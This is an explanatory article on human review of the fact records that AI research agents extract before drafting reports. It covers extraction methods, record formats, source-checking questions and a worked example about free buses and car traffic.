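# Human review of extracted facts before an AI research agent writes its report

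## How AI research agents produce reports and where a person can step in

An AI research agent is software that takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer them, mostly under the name "deep research", and people use them for literature reviews, market analysis and similar work. The reports contain errors, and fluent text makes some of them hard to spot. To reduce these errors, a person could check the collected facts before the agent writes the report and remove any that are wrong, unsupported or one-sided.

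At the core of an agent sits a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a given text, piece by piece. On its own, a language model only produces words. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools: the model writes out an action, such as a search query, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result joins the text from which the model produces its next action. The minimal setup in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. The fetched pages make up an evidence pool *D*. From the user's question *q* and this pool, the model generates the report *r*:

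*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

Here *f* is the language model itself.

Agents differ in how much the model decides. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a system for systematic literature reviews, uses the AI company Anthropic's distinction between workflows, where developers fix the order of the steps, and agents, which direct their own process. PARIS combines the two by fixing the order of the steps but letting a model decide how to do each one. A fixed order makes it easier to add a human check because the software has a definite place to stop and wait.

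### From question to report

A research pipeline is a chain of AI steps that searches for sources, extracts facts from them and writes a report. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) describe one that their company, Zeta Alpha, built. A user might ask it, for example, whether a low-emission zone improved a city's air.

A first agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan and a list of tasks. Each task pairs a search query with a short description of what to look for, such as pollution readings from before and after the zone opened. The system retrieves many documents for each task, and several reader agents read them in parallel batches. They extract the relevant evidence and tag each piece with an identifier for its source document.

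A reader agent usually extracts claims, which are statements that evidence can show to be true or false, such as "Nitrogen dioxide in the zone fell by 12 percent in the first year." A fact record stores a claim together with its source, the passage behind it and a review status. Despite its name, the record holds only a candidate fact. If the cited study does give the figure of 12 percent, the claim is supported, but it may still be false because the study measured badly. An accurate claim can also mislead, for instance if the agent kept the reading from inside the zone and left out a rise in the streets around it. This one-sidedness in wording, framing or selection is called slant.

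Next, an aggregator agent merges the readers' output into a small report for each task. It can drop duplicates, point out conflicts and discard weak evidence, so a person who sees only its output can't tell what it removed. The orchestrator then checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or calls the writer. The writer is the drafting model, the language model that composes the report from the collected facts. Finally, the system turns the document identifiers into a bibliography.

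Each step in the agent's research builds on the results of earlier steps. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formalizes this as a research state, which contains the current plan, the evidence so far and the agent's own intermediate notes. Every action updates this state, so a mistaken note becomes input for later steps, just as a web page does.

Some pipelines separate gathering from writing more strictly than others. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent builds a knowledge base and marks it as complete, and then a second agent writes the report without web access, using the base as its only source of facts. The handover between them is a natural point for a person to check the facts. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep Cognition, a system built around constant user involvement. Its agent revises the report while it is still searching, and the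 state of the report helps determine the next queries, so there is no point at which all the facts have been collected and none of the report has been written.

### Reviewing the plan, the facts or the draft

A person can step in at three points. They can review the plan to influence what will enter the pool *D*, review the extracted facts to edit *D* itself, or review the draft to edit *r*. The second option is called fact review. In it, a person approves, corrects or strikes fact records before the drafting model starts, and struck records are barred from the report.

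| Review point | What the person sees | What can still change | Cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sub-questions, search terms and scope, but no findings | Everything, cheaply | The search goes the wrong way and relevant sources never come in |
| Extracted facts | Short claims, each with a source and a passage | Which facts reach the drafting model; more searching is still possible | A wrong claim can turn up in several sections and hold up a conclusion |
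| Finished draft | The whole argument in prose, with citations | Wording and single passages; new research means another run | The error reaches the reader |

Commercial products have mostly let people step in at the start and the end. Ye and colleagues found in mid-2025 that users of the leading systems typically submitted a question, waited 5 to 30 minutes and received a finished report. Google's Gemini showed users a research plan for approval, but they could not interrupt it after that. They could only edit the result or ask follow-up questions.

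Some evidence suggests that intervening early helps more than intervening late. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let agents ask clarifying questions at different stages and scored how closely the final report matched a target report, out of 100. On 30 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7 without questions, 75.8 with questions during planning, 75.3 during research and 74.3 during writing. For Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, questions during planning alone raised the score from 53.5 to 62.3, also a larger gain than at either later stage. Both models scored highest when they could ask questions at all three stages.

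I would not stretch this result to cover fact review, though.

A language model with private access to the target report played the user in nearly all runs, and the score measures fit with what that user wanted, not factual accuracy. Across seven models and 100 tasks, the interactive version, in which the user answered questions, did worse in 19.9 percent of cases.

Unlike fact review, plan review can prevent gaps. Cruz and colleagues point out that a source missed during the search cannot be recovered during the writing. In one of their test runs, on chatbots and student learning, a check showed that only one of the 79 collected papers predated 2023. The researcher asked for a wider search, and the final set of 100 papers included 19 from before that year. Someone checking facts one by one could have approved every fact from the original 79 papers without noticing that older work was missing.

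Reviewing an agent's plan cannot catch wrong facts, because they are not in the plan yet. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) split the output of six research agents into single claims and compared these with the pages the agents had retrieved. Between 22 and 32 percent of the claims either had no support in the retrieved pages or cited the wrong document. The team had picked or built the 100 tasks to provoke such errors, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. A person can spot both kinds of error by comparing a claim with the passage it cites.

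The same study suggests that a reviewer loses little by waiting until the search has ended. In the five systems whose planning the team could observe, the agents based only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of planned steps on an earlier false claim. However, in the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run, which could favor stepping in sooner.

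A person reviewing a draft can see the whole report, but tracing a claim back to its evidence takes several steps. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of research agents for *InterDeepResearch*. One often wanted to trace a conclusion to its source but found it "very cumbersome" to locate the right source and then the right passage in it.

### Two systems that involve experts

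*Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a process close to fact review. The process produces reference reports for grading research agents on 300 very hard questions, some of which require more than 1,000 web pages. A pipeline extracts single facts, each tied to a web address, derives "insights" from them, and places both in a graph whose links run from evidence to conclusion. Experts then refine the graph and connect the higher insights to the facts beneath them, using search tools and small programs to help check facts and calculations. The interface shows facts, intermediate insights and overall conclusions in different colours, and displays the text and source of any point the expert selects.

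Besides checking quotations, the expert has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the facts under it, which takes knowledge of the field. Experts can also correct the text later, through a dashboard, while a writer agent produces it. In a sample report on painkillers, tags link sentences to individual facts and insights, so anyone who later doubts a fact can find the sentences that rely on it.

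*TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the drug company Roche in which experts review the draft report. The system assesses whether acting on a particular biological target, such as a protein, is likely to harm patients. Several agents each research and write one section, and others combine the sections into an overall risk assessment. The experts review one section at a time and can rewrite text, add information, upload sources or send the section back to its agent with a request. The stated reason for working by section is that a mistake in an early one, such as a wrong account of what happens to animals that lack the gene, would otherwise spread into the sections that build on it. However, the paper also says this review happens after the system has generated an initial report, when the mistake may already have spread.

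Zheng and colleagues tested the loop with 12 prepared requests, which led to changes in 470 sentences. A single expert judged 72.6 percent of the changes beneficial, 22.1 percent neutral and 5.3 percent harmful. Requests to make sections consistent with each other had the highest share of harmful changes, at 14.3 percent. Late repairs can therefore introduce new errors. Because the requests were prepared in advance, the test measures how the system responds to a correction, not whether an expert would have noticed the problem. Dong and colleagues do not report how many errors their experts found.

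The presence of a review step is not evidence that it works. Measuring two rates would help show whether it does. The catch rate is the share of wrong facts that a reviewer strikes or corrects, and the false-strike rate is the share of sound facts that a reviewer strikes. Both are worth measuring because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

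### Arguments for and against reviewing facts

Reviewing facts before drafting is useful mainly because each check is small. A fact record is short and comes with its source, so the reviewer only has to compare one claim with one passage. There is no surrounding prose to make a weak claim sound better than it is. Rejecting a claim at this stage also prevents the drafting model from repeating it in the summary, body and conclusion, where an editor would have to find each copy. This works only if the drafting model uses only the approved records, and it can still introduce errors of its own.

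But extracting facts can lose context. Dong and colleagues ran into this problem in their own pipeline, so after extracting the facts, they have a language model write a summary, up to about 1,000 words long, of useful material that the facts and insights leave out, including tables, formulas and unresolved tensions. The agent also uses these summaries to write the report. In the painkiller sample, the sentence that introduces a formula is tagged only with such a summary, so a person who reviewed only the individual facts would not have seen the material behind it.

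The number of items to review is also a problem. Dong and colleagues show a graph for one report with 551 points, each a fact, insight or conclusion. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take more than nine hours. Pan and colleagues assumed that showing users every piece of information would overwhelm them, so they designed their system to group the material by research step instead. Grouping makes a long list easier to navigate, but someone still has to read the items.

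The reviewer must also judge each record without knowing how the agent will use it. A doubtful statistic might appear in a passing remark or support the main conclusion, and the draft may never use many of the facts that took time to check. No one can tell yet whether the report will answer the question or give one side too much room. The list of facts is probably the better place to catch misread sources and wrong numbers, since the evidence is right there. Checking balance and argument requires a draft, so a person with time for only one check has to decide which kind of error would do more damage.

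## Turning sources into facts that a person can inspect

How much a reviewer can catch in a list of facts depends on how the agent put the list together. Take an invented town that has stopped charging bus fares. Someone asks a research agent whether the free buses cut car traffic, and the agent comes back with four claims:

- A: Bus ridership rose 40 percent, according to a press release from the town council.
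- B: Car trips fell 3 percent, according to a university study, with a 95% interval from a 7 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.
- C: The scheme is wasteful, according to a newspaper column.
- D: The scheme costs about €6.67 for each car trip avoided.

The interval in B is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the study's data. It includes zero, so car traffic may not have changed at all. D appears in no source. The agent calculated it from the scheme's yearly cost of €2 million, the 10 million car trips that people made each year before the scheme, and the 3 percent fall in B:

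€2,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.03) ≈ €6.67

### From a page to a list of claims

The agent starts by choosing the passages to extract claims from. If it reads only abstracts, the claims may come out too confident. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged how strong the main results of academic papers were. In some fields, it usually judged a result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study covered only one model and a few journals from one publisher. In *AutoVerifier* (2026), Du, Dinh and colleagues ran their claim-checking system on a quantum computing paper that limited a result to the "best-performing instance" in its methods sections but not in its abstract or conclusion. The paper also reported a speed-up of up to 80 times, which came from one outlier, while the median was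 about 5 to 7 times.

An agent can also miss B's interval by skipping tables. The experiments in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) used only running text and left out tables, figures and equations. A pipeline built the same way would miss an interval that appears only in a table.

Next, the agent turns the chosen passages into claims. *PaperTrail* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, has a model write zero or more claims for each paragraph of a paper. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a more careful method from Microsoft Research that works sentence by sentence, in three stages.

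In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute, and cuts the rest. One test sentence described an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify kept the 600 rotations and dropped "mind blowing". To reduce chance errors, the model answers three times, and the sentence moves on only if the model finds something checkable at least twice. Claimify would probably discard the columnist's "wasteful" in C as an opinion. A pipeline can still record that the columnist holds this view, because anyone can check that in the newspaper. The record has to name the columnist, or the opinion will look like a finding.

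The disambiguation stage handles sentences with more than one possible meaning. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify discards the whole sentence. It discarded at most 5.4 percent of sentences for this reason, depending on the model.

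In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into separate claims and restores the context that each one needs. "It fell 3 percent" is useless in a list unless the claim names what fell. Claimify usually puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reviewer can see which words did not come from the sentence itself. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a checklist that a second model uses to test whether the claims stand alone, based only on the original question, the sentence and its surroundings. Metropolitansky and Larson say Claimify may overlook a missing date and accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no phrase in it has two meanings, even though nobody can check the claim without knowing the period.

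Several passages often yield the same claim, so the agent then merges duplicates. *CREDENCE* (2026), another extraction framework, aims for a list in which no two claims from a sentence are near-paraphrases. Merging saves the reviewer time, but it can lose information. If the abstract of the university study says that car trips fell 3 percent and the results section adds the interval, the program may keep only the shorter statement and drop the interval. It may also merge "car trips fell" with "car traffic fell", although traffic can mean distance driven.

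Finally, the agent attaches the source. A model that copies out a supporting sentence may alter it or make one up. To prevent this, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses ordinary software to give every sentence an identifier. The model returns only the identifiers of the sentences it wants, and the software discards any that don't exist and looks up the rest. The quotations are always genuine, though the model can still choose irrelevant ones.

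Many sentences carry no citation because an earlier one already gave it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for research agents, recover these citations when they extract claims from finished reports. For a sentence *s*, a model finds the set *R*(*s*) of earlier sentences on which it depends. The sources to check are then the sentence's own citations *C*(*s*) plus the citations of those earlier sentences:

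*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*k*), for every *k* in *R*(*s*)

For example, if a report cites a source for the efficiency of a solar cell and explains the cause in the next sentence without a citation, the second sentence inherits the source of the first. The inherited source is only a candidate, because it may contain nothing about the cause. The same technique should help an agent that extracts claims from a review article or policy paper that cites each source once per paragraph.

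The agent must also decide how much text to store as the passage. According to *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the best length depends on the claim. Claims that summarized long documents needed long passages, and claims that joined two separate facts worked best with medium ones. These results concern how well a model can back up its claims. How much text suits a human checker is still an open question, and the paper proposes measuring people's success rate and time per item to answer it.

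### Three tests of an extracted claim

Metropolitansky and Larson propose that extracted claims should pass three tests, which they call entailment, coverage and decontextualization.

Entailment means that if the source text is true, the claim must be true. A text about the programming language Plankalkül contains the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998." The claim that Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998 passes because the previous sentence makes clear what "it" is. Another text called the Eiffel Tower the centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair and mentioned that some critics disliked it. The extracted claim described critics "present at" the fair, and it fails because that detail is not in the text. A claim also fails if it adds a true detail that the source doesn't support. An extractor wrote "NASA's Curiosity rover" from a text that never mentioned NASA. The rover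 is NASA's, but a reader can't confirm that from the source.

Coverage means that the claims include everything checkable in the source text and nothing that isn't checkable. For example, the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" is covered by two claims, that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. The claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes fail because they keep the opinion and omit both numbers.

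Decontextualization is about whether a claim can stand alone. Metropolitansky and Larson measure whether the missing context would change the result of a fact-check, rather than asking people whether the claim looks complete. For each claim *c*, a model writes a fuller version, *c*max, with all the context from the source. A search collects evidence for each version, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. Missing context counts as harmful if the evidence for *c* supports *c* but not *c*max, or if only *c*max is supported.

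A claim passes if it says "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, since only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" fails if Smith said it in a podcast about electric vehicles, because a search might turn up Smith opposing regulation in other fields. The failure is harder to notice in "Miller has been described as an architect." The source sentence calls Miller an architect of immigration policy, but a search could wrongly confirm the claim with a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

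Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which contained 6,490 sentences. Three people marked 63 percent of the sentences as containing a factual claim. The four methods then produced more than 73,000 claims with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the results in percent, and those in the last column are based on evidence from Google.

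| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable elements kept | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims without harmful gaps in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 |

VeriScore's claims were as faithful as Claimify's, but VeriScore lost almost half of the checkable content. DnD kept the most checkable content, but it also kept about four fifths of the opinions and other uncheckable material, which a reviewer would have to remove. Much of Claimify's lead comes from its selection stage. Without that stage, its overall coverage score fell from 83.7 to 54.4.

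The last column is the most worrying for a human reviewer, because even with the best method, about one claim in five lacked context that mattered, and such a claim can look complete. Language models produced most of these scores, although they disagreed with the researchers on only 5 of 80 claims in a check of the entailment test. The texts were also chatbot answers, so extraction from studies and press releases could go better or worse.

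### How much to put in one claim

Many extraction methods also aim for atomicity, meaning that each claim contains one piece of information. Metropolitansky and Larson don't test for it because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but the California claim can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

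Small claims are easy to check, but they lose qualifiers such as time, place or condition. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe a conflict between splitting claims and restoring their context. Large claims keep the context but mix true and false parts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example claim that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a reviewer who can only approve or strike the claim must either accept the wrong year or discard the correct population figure.

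Liu and colleagues solve this by storing a core claim, here the population, with the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A checker can then reject one qualifier and keep the rest. They tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, for which people had already judged the share of correct facts. With the largest Qwen model they tried, the estimated share differed from the human figure by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the parts were scored separately, compared with 0.092 when each claim was scored as a whole.

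Grouping can also help a checker find errors. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) started with 5,755 small claims from medical answers, which physicians had marked as true or false. Annotators grouped them into 2,524 larger units, for instance by joining a lab value to its normal range. Six language models then judged both versions. Each model got a score from 0 to 1 that combined how many of the false claims it found with how often it was right when it called a claim false. All six scored higher with the larger units, and GPT-5.4 rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Some of the gain came from clearer wording, but for units that merged several claims, about three quarters came from the grouping itself. Among these, units that linked claims by cause or condition gained the most. Splitting "A because B" leaves two claims that may both be true even if B did not cause A.

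The benefit depended on good grouping and a capable checker. When software formed the groups, four of the six models did worse than with the small claims. Iqbal and colleagues also keep unrelated facts apart, because a false statement is easier to overlook among true ones. Splitting does not always help. On short claims that came with their evidence, Liu and colleagues got the best results by not splitting at all. One model scored 87.6 out of 100 on whole claims and 83.5 with their own method. One reason was that a single rejected part could cause an otherwise sound claim to be rejected.

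All of these checkers were language models. A person with the source open can recover lost context more easily, but must first notice that something is missing.

B shows how hard that can be. Suppose the study reports "Car trips fell by 3% (95% interval: −7% to +1%)". An extractor that aims for one piece of information per claim may put the estimate in one claim and the interval in another. The interval means little alone, so a later step may drop it. If the model also smooths the wording, the remaining record reads:

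*Free buses cut car trips by 3 percent.*

A reviewer who checks the passage for the 3 percent will find it and may well approve the record. But the record states an uncertain estimate as certain, and "cut" implies that the buses caused a fall that the source sentence only reports. An automatic check might not help. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims, treats a confidence interval as central only if the claim mentions one, so it could pass a claim whose interval was dropped.

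Language models often drop such limits. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, stated results too broadly in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Most of the ten overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The study tested summaries, but extracting a single claim also requires a model to restate a result in fewer words.

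The missing interval also makes D look more certain than it is. If car trips fell 7 percent, the scheme avoided 700,000 trips at about €2.86 each, but if they rose 1 percent, it avoided none and there is no cost per avoided trip.

### What a fact record should hold

A reviewer can only catch such a loss if the record contains more than the claim. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, proposes a format for agents that run experiments and write papers. Agents already log every model call, but a log of thousands of calls doesn't show a scientist which measurement supports a sentence. The proposed format therefore makes each claim a separate object with an identifier and links to its evidence.

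Each link, called an evidence binding, records the claim, the piece of evidence, the exact place in that evidence, the value the agent took from there, and the role the evidence plays. In one of the paper's examples, a draft gives a result of 87.4, but the binding points to a table of measurements where the value is 84.7, so a checking program marks the claim as failed. Anyone can then find the mistake without reading the log.

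Applied to the free buses, good records might look like this:

| Field | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The council reports that bus ridership rose 40 percent after fares ended | Car trips fell an estimated 3 percent in the first free year (95% interval: 7 percent fall to 1 percent rise) | A newspaper columnist calls the scheme wasteful | The scheme costs about €6.67 per car trip avoided, if trips fell 3 percent |
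| Exact passage | "Ridership is up 40% since fares ended." | "Car trips fell by 3% (95% interval: −7% to +1%)." | "This is a wasteful scheme." | None; the record shows the calculation |
| Location | Second paragraph | Results section, page 14 | Last paragraph | None |
| Source and date | Council press release, March 2026 | University study, June 2026 | Newspaper column, July 2026 | Research agent, August 2026 |
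| How the value was obtained | Council's own figure, no method given | Estimate from traffic counts | Opinion | Agent's calculation |
| Derives from | No other record | No other record | No other record | B and the records for the cost and the yearly trips |
| Status | Awaiting review | Awaiting review | Awaiting review | Awaiting review |

The row on how the value was obtained lets a reviewer tell a measurement from a guess. Du and colleagues sort claims into five levels: experimental data, simulations, theoretical estimates, citations of other work, and unsupported assertions by the author. The levels describe the kind of evidence, not its quality, so a careless measurement still counts as experimental data. An agent's own calculation does not clearly fit any of the five, so a research pipeline needs another category for records like D.

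D also needs links to the records it was derived from, like the links in the graph that Dong and colleagues built. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) defines such links formally. Each claim has a set of alternative justifications, and each justification is a set of items that the claim rests on. The system also stores which person or model derived the claim, when, and in response to what request. D has one justification with three members, so an error in any of them undermines it. If ticket data confirmed the council's 40 percent, A would have two justifications and could still be supported if one failed. When a reviewer strikes or corrects B, software can use these links to find every record that depends on it.

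Yin and colleagues suggest status verdicts such as supported, unsupported, contradicted and "needs human review". Each verdict includes the name of the person or program that gave it, and the version if it was a program. The system adds new verdicts without overwriting old ones, so a person can later see that a program passed B before a reviewer restored its interval. The format also calls for a web address or a digital fingerprint of each source file. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to tell whether a page has changed since the agent read it.

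All this takes effort to produce and to read. Yin and colleagues suggest storing basic identifiers for most items and detailed evidence bindings only for selected claims. They have not tested the format with reviewers, and they call how large each claim should be the hardest open question. Reviewers will ignore such records if they don't make unsupported claims easier to find. One test Yin and colleagues propose is to have people review papers written by agents with and without the records, and to compare how long they take to find those claims.

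## Checking a fact against its source and against other evidence

With the claim, the passage and the source side by side, a reviewer can work through five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the passage?
3. Does the passage support the whole claim, including its numbers, dates, scope and qualifiers?
4. Is the source reliable on this point, and is it current?
5. Does other evidence agree?

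The first two take little time, and if the answer to either is no, the rest can wait until someone finds the right source.

Language models sometimes invent references. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks the citations in scientific manuscripts, and cites a test in which 13 models invented between 14 and 95 percent of their references. An agent that searches the web has less need to invent a source, but it can still mix up real ones, for example by giving one paper's title with another paper's identifier. The reviewer should therefore open the link and compare the title, authors and date with the record. A failed database search is only weak evidence that a source doesn't exist. Samsonau had a language model judge 379 of the program's warnings, and it classed 60 percent of them as false alarms. These arose mostly because an early version of the program looked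 papers up by title alone.

A genuine passage can also mislead if the agent saw only part of the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. Luna worked mainly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that ends after "Car trips fell by 3%" leaves out the interval that follows, but a reviewer who reads a few sentences on either side of the passage in the source will see it.

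Comparing the claim with the passage takes more care. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misquotations into nine types, which reviewers can use as a checklist. Some are easy to see, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or a wrong name. Others require the reviewer to understand the passage. For example, the claim may extend a result about Twitter to all social media, or the passage may support only half of the claim.

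In one published example, researchers wrote that recent studies recommended holding three focus groups. A study they cited had only counted the focus groups in other papers, which held from 1 to 96. The team that did the count later checked 205 articles that cited its study and found that 50.7 percent had presented a description as a recommendation. A reviewer can catch such errors by underlining every number, date, name, limit and verb in the claim and looking for each one in the source passage.

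A source can be reliable on one point and weak on another. For example, a town council knows when it ended bus fares, but it has an interest in reporting high ridership. A source can also go out of date, or its publisher may withdraw it. Samsonau's program compares cited papers with a database of more than 60,000 retractions, a check that few people make by hand.

Other evidence counts for more if it is independent. Du and colleagues examined a case in which a paper claimed a speed advantage for a quantum computer. Four papers supported the claim, but each shared at least four of six authors with the original. Three independent papers disputed it. The original reported a total running time of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds for the quantum computer, which left out about 2 seconds of preparation.

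It also helps to search for evidence against a claim. Singha Roy and colleagues use one agent to find supporting evidence in the cited documents and another to find evidence that limits or contradicts the claim. A model then scores each of a report's main conclusions from 1 to 5 on how far it goes beyond the combined evidence, where 1 means not at all. They tested seven research systems on four sets of questions. At least 22 percent of each system's conclusions on each set scored 3 or more, which the team considers materially misleading. Checking citations one at a time can miss this problem, because every cited source may support a conclusion that leaves out important conditions. The scores are rough, though, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the high ones.

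### Supported and true are different things

Suppose the council counted only ticket buyers before fares ended and every passenger afterward. Its press release would still support the claim that ridership rose 40 percent, but the claim would be false because the earlier count left out everyone with a pass.

A claim can also be true even though the source cited for it doesn't support it. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives an example in which an article by Lowe is cited for the claim that drinking alcohol raises the risk of esophageal cancer. The claim is true, but Lowe's article is about treatment and never mentions causes.

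*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model give one verdict on the citation and another on the fact. The model may use additional sources to judge the fact, but a bad citation still fails even if those sources support the claim. A fact record could hold both verdicts, because the two problems need different fixes. A true claim with a bad citation needs a new source. If a claim has a good citation but is false, the reviewer should strike it. If it is only doubtful, the record can attribute it to the source, as in "The council reports that ridership rose 40 percent."

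### Three verdicts and the compound sentence

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) defines three verdicts for sentences in research reports. The last column below adds what a reviewer would usually do next.

| Verdict | When it applies | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Sources back every part, and no equally credible source contradicts any of it | Approve |
| Inconclusive | Some part has neither direct support nor a credible refutation, or the evidence conflicts with no clear resolution | Narrow the claim or look for more evidence |
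| Contradicted | A reliable source refutes some part, and no equally strong source backs it | Correct or strike |

Huang and colleagues base these verdicts on the published evidence as a whole, so a claim needs more than a good citation to count as "supported". The same three labels can also describe how well the cited source alone supports a claim.

Missing evidence is easy to confuse with contrary evidence. If a page won't load, or a study measured something under different conditions, the check is inconclusive. *CompareDR* explicitly instructs the model not to treat either case as a contradiction.

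A compound sentence gets the worst verdict that any of its parts receives. Take the sentence "The town ended bus fares, and car trips fell 12 percent." The first half is right, but the university study's interval runs only to a 7 percent fall, so the sentence as a whole counts as contradicted. With 0 for contradicted, 1 for inconclusive and 2 for supported, the rule for a sentence with *n* parts is:

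verdict(sentence) = min(verdict(part 1), …, verdict(part *n*))

Long sentences often fail because every part must be supported. If each of four parts has a 90 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all four are supported is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. When a compound sentence fails, the reviewer should find the unsupported part and split or correct the sentence.

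### Correcting fact B

Suppose B reaches the reviewer in its shortened form, "Free buses cut car trips by 3 percent."

| Question | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, a university study from June 2026 |
| Does it contain the passage? | Yes, on page 14: "Car trips fell by 3% (95% interval: −7% to +1%)." |
| Does the passage support the whole claim? | Only in part: the 3 percent matches, but the interval is missing and "cut" claims a cause |
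| Is the source reliable and current? | It uses traffic counts, but covers only the first free year |
| Does other evidence agree? | The rise in bus ridership doesn't settle it, because the new passengers may have walked or cycled before |

The missing interval is the most serious problem, because it includes zero. If the researchers calculated the interval in the usual way, as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the standard error in percentage points is:

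8 ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.04

The estimate is then about 1.5 standard errors from zero. If free buses had changed nothing, chance would still produce a rise or fall of at least 3 percent about 14 percent of the time.

Striking B would remove the only measurement of car traffic, which is what the user asked about. The drafting model would have to answer from a press release about bus ridership and a columnist's opinion. D would have to go too, since its calculation uses the 3 percent. The study is also informative despite its uncertainty, because a fall much larger than 7 percent would not fit its data. A corrected record keeps this information:

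*Car trips fell an estimated 3 percent in the first free year, but the data are also compatible with no fall (95% interval: 7 percent fall to 1 percent rise).*

"Free buses had no effect on car traffic" would be an overcorrection, since a 7 percent fall is compatible with the data too.

A report can word its conclusions more carefully without dropping them. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. The new conclusions could keep the same central point while adding its limits. Providing only the instructions or only the documents helped much less.

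Deleting a claim is the better choice when no accurate version of it would help answer the question, for example when its source is invented and no real source can replace it.

### What automated checkers supply

Software can gather evidence before the reviewer looks at a claim. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, present a tool that splits a text into atomic claims, searches the web for each one and picks out relevant passages. A language model then judges whether each passage supports the claim and explains why. The user sees the passage, the judgement, the explanation and the type of source, such as a news site or a scientific article. The tool also calculates a credibility score for each sentence and for the whole text:

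credibility = number of supporting pieces of evidence ÷ total number of pieces

Users can exclude blogs, for example, and watch the score change. But the formula gives every piece of evidence equal weight, so if two newspapers repeat the council's press release, the claim that ridership rose 40 percent can get a perfect score from a single source.

The team tested the tool on about 1,000 answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 in which people had marked the errors. The tool scored 0.84 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.87 on Llama's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well it finds errors without raising false alarms. Methods that asked a model to find the errors directly scored about 0.4 lower.

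The results depended heavily on finding the right evidence. When the team replaced the component that selects passages with a standard keyword method, the score on ChatGPT's answers fell to 0.46. The team also examined 30 wrong verdicts and traced 53.3 percent to bad retrieval, 26.7 percent to badly split claims and 20 percent to errors in judging the evidence. In one case, the claim was about Java tea but the retrieved passage was about black tea. A reviewer who read the evidence before the verdict would spot that mismatch at once.

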